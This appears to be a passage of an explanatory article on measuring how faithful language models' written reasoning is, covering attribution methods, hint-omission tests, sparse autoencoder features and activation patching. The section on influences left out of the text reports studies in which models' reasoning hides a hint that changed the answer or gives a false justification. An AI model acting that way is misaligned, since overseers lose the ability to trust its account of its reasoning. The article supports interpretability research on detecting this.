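CAGE can also hide arrows below a chosen weight to make the graph easier to read. This cut-off imposes sparsity on the graph and can hide much of the attribution. If forty sentences each have a weight of 0.025 on the answer, a cut-off of 0.03 hides all of them.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read images as well as text. It adds up direct and indirect paths through the written reasoning and gives higher scores to tokens that both receive and pass on a lot of influence.

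### Removing one step at a time

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, measures how each part of a text affects every later part. It divides the question, the reasoning and the final answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs. It then removes one unit at a time, feeds the remaining text through the model and records how the log-probability of each later unit changes. A question with four units and an output with twenty need only 24 removals, because each removal measures the effect on all later units at once.

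AttriCoT then fits a linear model to these measurements. When units are removed one at a time, a unit's fitted weight is the fall in log-probability caused by removing it. Wei and colleagues switched off an optional penalty like ContextCite's, so the fitting did not cause the sharp fall in entropy at the end of the output.

They tested the rankings by removing up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measuring how far the log-probability of each later unit fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A larger area means a better ranking. The models marked "DeepSeek" were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

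| Source of the ranking | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with pairs also removed | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors (better version) | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, given an example | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| The model itself (better prompt) | 107.3 | 117.8 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

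Thought Anchors, an earlier method by Bogdan and colleagues, also removes units one at a time, but it measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The last two rows are rankings that a language model wrote on request. They did much worse, even when the model was ranking its own reasoning. AttriCoT was also ahead on the other four datasets, except on logic puzzles with Qwen 3 8B, where Thought Anchors was slightly better.

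AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because it ranks units by their effect on log-probability, which is also what the test measures. The comparison has no random baseline, so it shows which rankings are better but not how much better they are than chance.

Removing one unit at a time can miss repeated reasoning, just as it can miss repeated sentences in a prompt. If a model writes "7 + 5 = 12" and later "so Ana has 12 apples", both lines may get scores near zero. Removing pairs can reveal their effect, but a text with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and AttriCoT's larger version tries only 100 of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that single removals and a linear model are limitations.

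AttriCoT also keeps the rest of the reasoning as the model wrote it. If "7" is removed from the question but "7 + 5 = 12" stays, the answer is probably still 12, so "7" gets little credit for the answer. Its influence appears in the score that links the question to the sum. A reader looking only at the scores for the answer would miss it, as in the example of words A and B. Other methods let the model rewrite its reasoning after a change, which captures indirect effects but requires much more computation.

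### Influences that the text leaves out

Knowing how every part of the text influences the others would still not show that the text includes the real reasons for the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the answer but is not mentioned in the reasoning, the text omits something that influenced the answer.

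Wei and colleagues cite studies which found that a model's reasoning can fail to mention a hint, or can give an elaborate but false justification for a wrong answer that the hint suggested. These studies include *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also cite more recent work by Von Arx and Deng, which suggests that the reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

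An attribution method can detect some of these omissions. If removing the hint from the prompt changes the answer, the hint gets a high score even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, and the heatmap may then be more faithful than the written reasoning.

A hint can also influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) looked for hint-related words in the intermediate layers of a small Llama model as it wrote its reasoning. These words often appeared in those layers near the word "answer", at transitions such as "however", and in phrases such as "given these". The paper also finds that reasoning without any mention of the hint can influence the prediction by making the alternatives less likely. A highlight on "however" that looks like noise may therefore mark a place where the hint affected the reasoning.

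In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the influences inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks down a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each model answered a question once directly and once after a chain of thought, and Wang and colleagues kept only the questions it answered the same way both times. They found the features that were active at the answer in both runs, subtracted them from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

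Across five models, the average fall ranged from 0.15 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.64 (Qwen 3 8B) on a logic dataset, and from 0.04 to 0.17 on GSM8K. Removing an equal number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared features mattered to the answer.

However, the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore share many internal features without those features having much effect on the answer.

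Wang and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning does not always mention features that have a causal role. In their example, a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features included some that respond to exam-style text and to translation from Chinese into English, neither of which the model gave as a reason. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the effect itself. The fall in probability comes from removing all the shared features in a layer together, so it doesn't show how much any one unmentioned feature mattered.

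### Reasoning tokens as stored results

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how written reasoning can be useful to a model without describing what the model does. They compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it can be in abbreviations or a private code, and it doesn't have to record how the person worked it out.

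Their numerical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, multiply the first five numbers by the same numbers in reverse order and add the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A program that computes each Catalan number from the previous ones needs all of "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" to produce 42, but a reader wouldn't consider that list an explanation of 42.

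Attribution doesn't fill this gap. Replacing each of the five numbers with zero in turn lowers the result by 28, 10, 4, 10 and 28. These scores are exactly right, and they show that the two 1s play different roles. But neither the scores nor a highlight of the top two numbers, 1 and 14, gives the rule.

The written tokens may not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It would write the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42. A highlight on "24" would correctly mark an influential token, but the reader would think the program had used 24 when it had used 14. The same problem arises with label encoding.

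This argument shows that models can do this, but not how often real models do. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may make models tend to use words with their usual meanings. If so, the reasoning may often reflect the computation fairly well, though it could still leave out most of the steps between one token and the next.

### Sparse features inside the model

Sparsity can also refer to a model's internal activity. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026, first posted July 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting made this activity sparser. They conclude that such prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models.

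Their measure is the share of units in the model's internal state that are close to zero, not the share of prompt words with low attribution scores. The larger of their two models, Pythia-2.8B, has 2,560 units in this state at each token. If only three were active, the state would be extremely sparse, but each of the three could still depend on every word in the prompt. Conversely, a single word could activate thousands of units. Sparse internal activity is therefore no reason to expect a short highlight to be faithful.

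The comparison also involved very little chain of thought. In one condition, the prompt contained three worked examples followed by a GSM8K problem, and in the other it contained only the problem. Chen and colleagues extracted features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The prompts differed in length and format as well as in the presence of reasoning steps. To separate these effects, the study would need a third condition with three examples that give only the answers.

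They then used activation patching to test whether the features affect the answer. They ran the model on the plain problem, replaced the values of some features with values from the worked-example run, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing only two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became at least twelve times as likely. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, this gave no reliable gain and often lowered the probability.

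This supports the limited claim that something in the larger model's state after reading worked examples can make the correct answer more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test shows the features can steer a direct answer, but not that the model depends on them when it answers normally. The test also doesn't check whether any written reasoning is accurate.

In the patching experiments, randomly chosen features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information was spread over many moderately active features, even though overall activity was sparse.

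A more technical reason may be that Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues object that the activations of the two autoencoders are not directly comparable. Feature 17 in one may have nothing to do with feature 17 in the other. A ranking based on the difference between their activations would then mean little, and a random choice could easily do as well.
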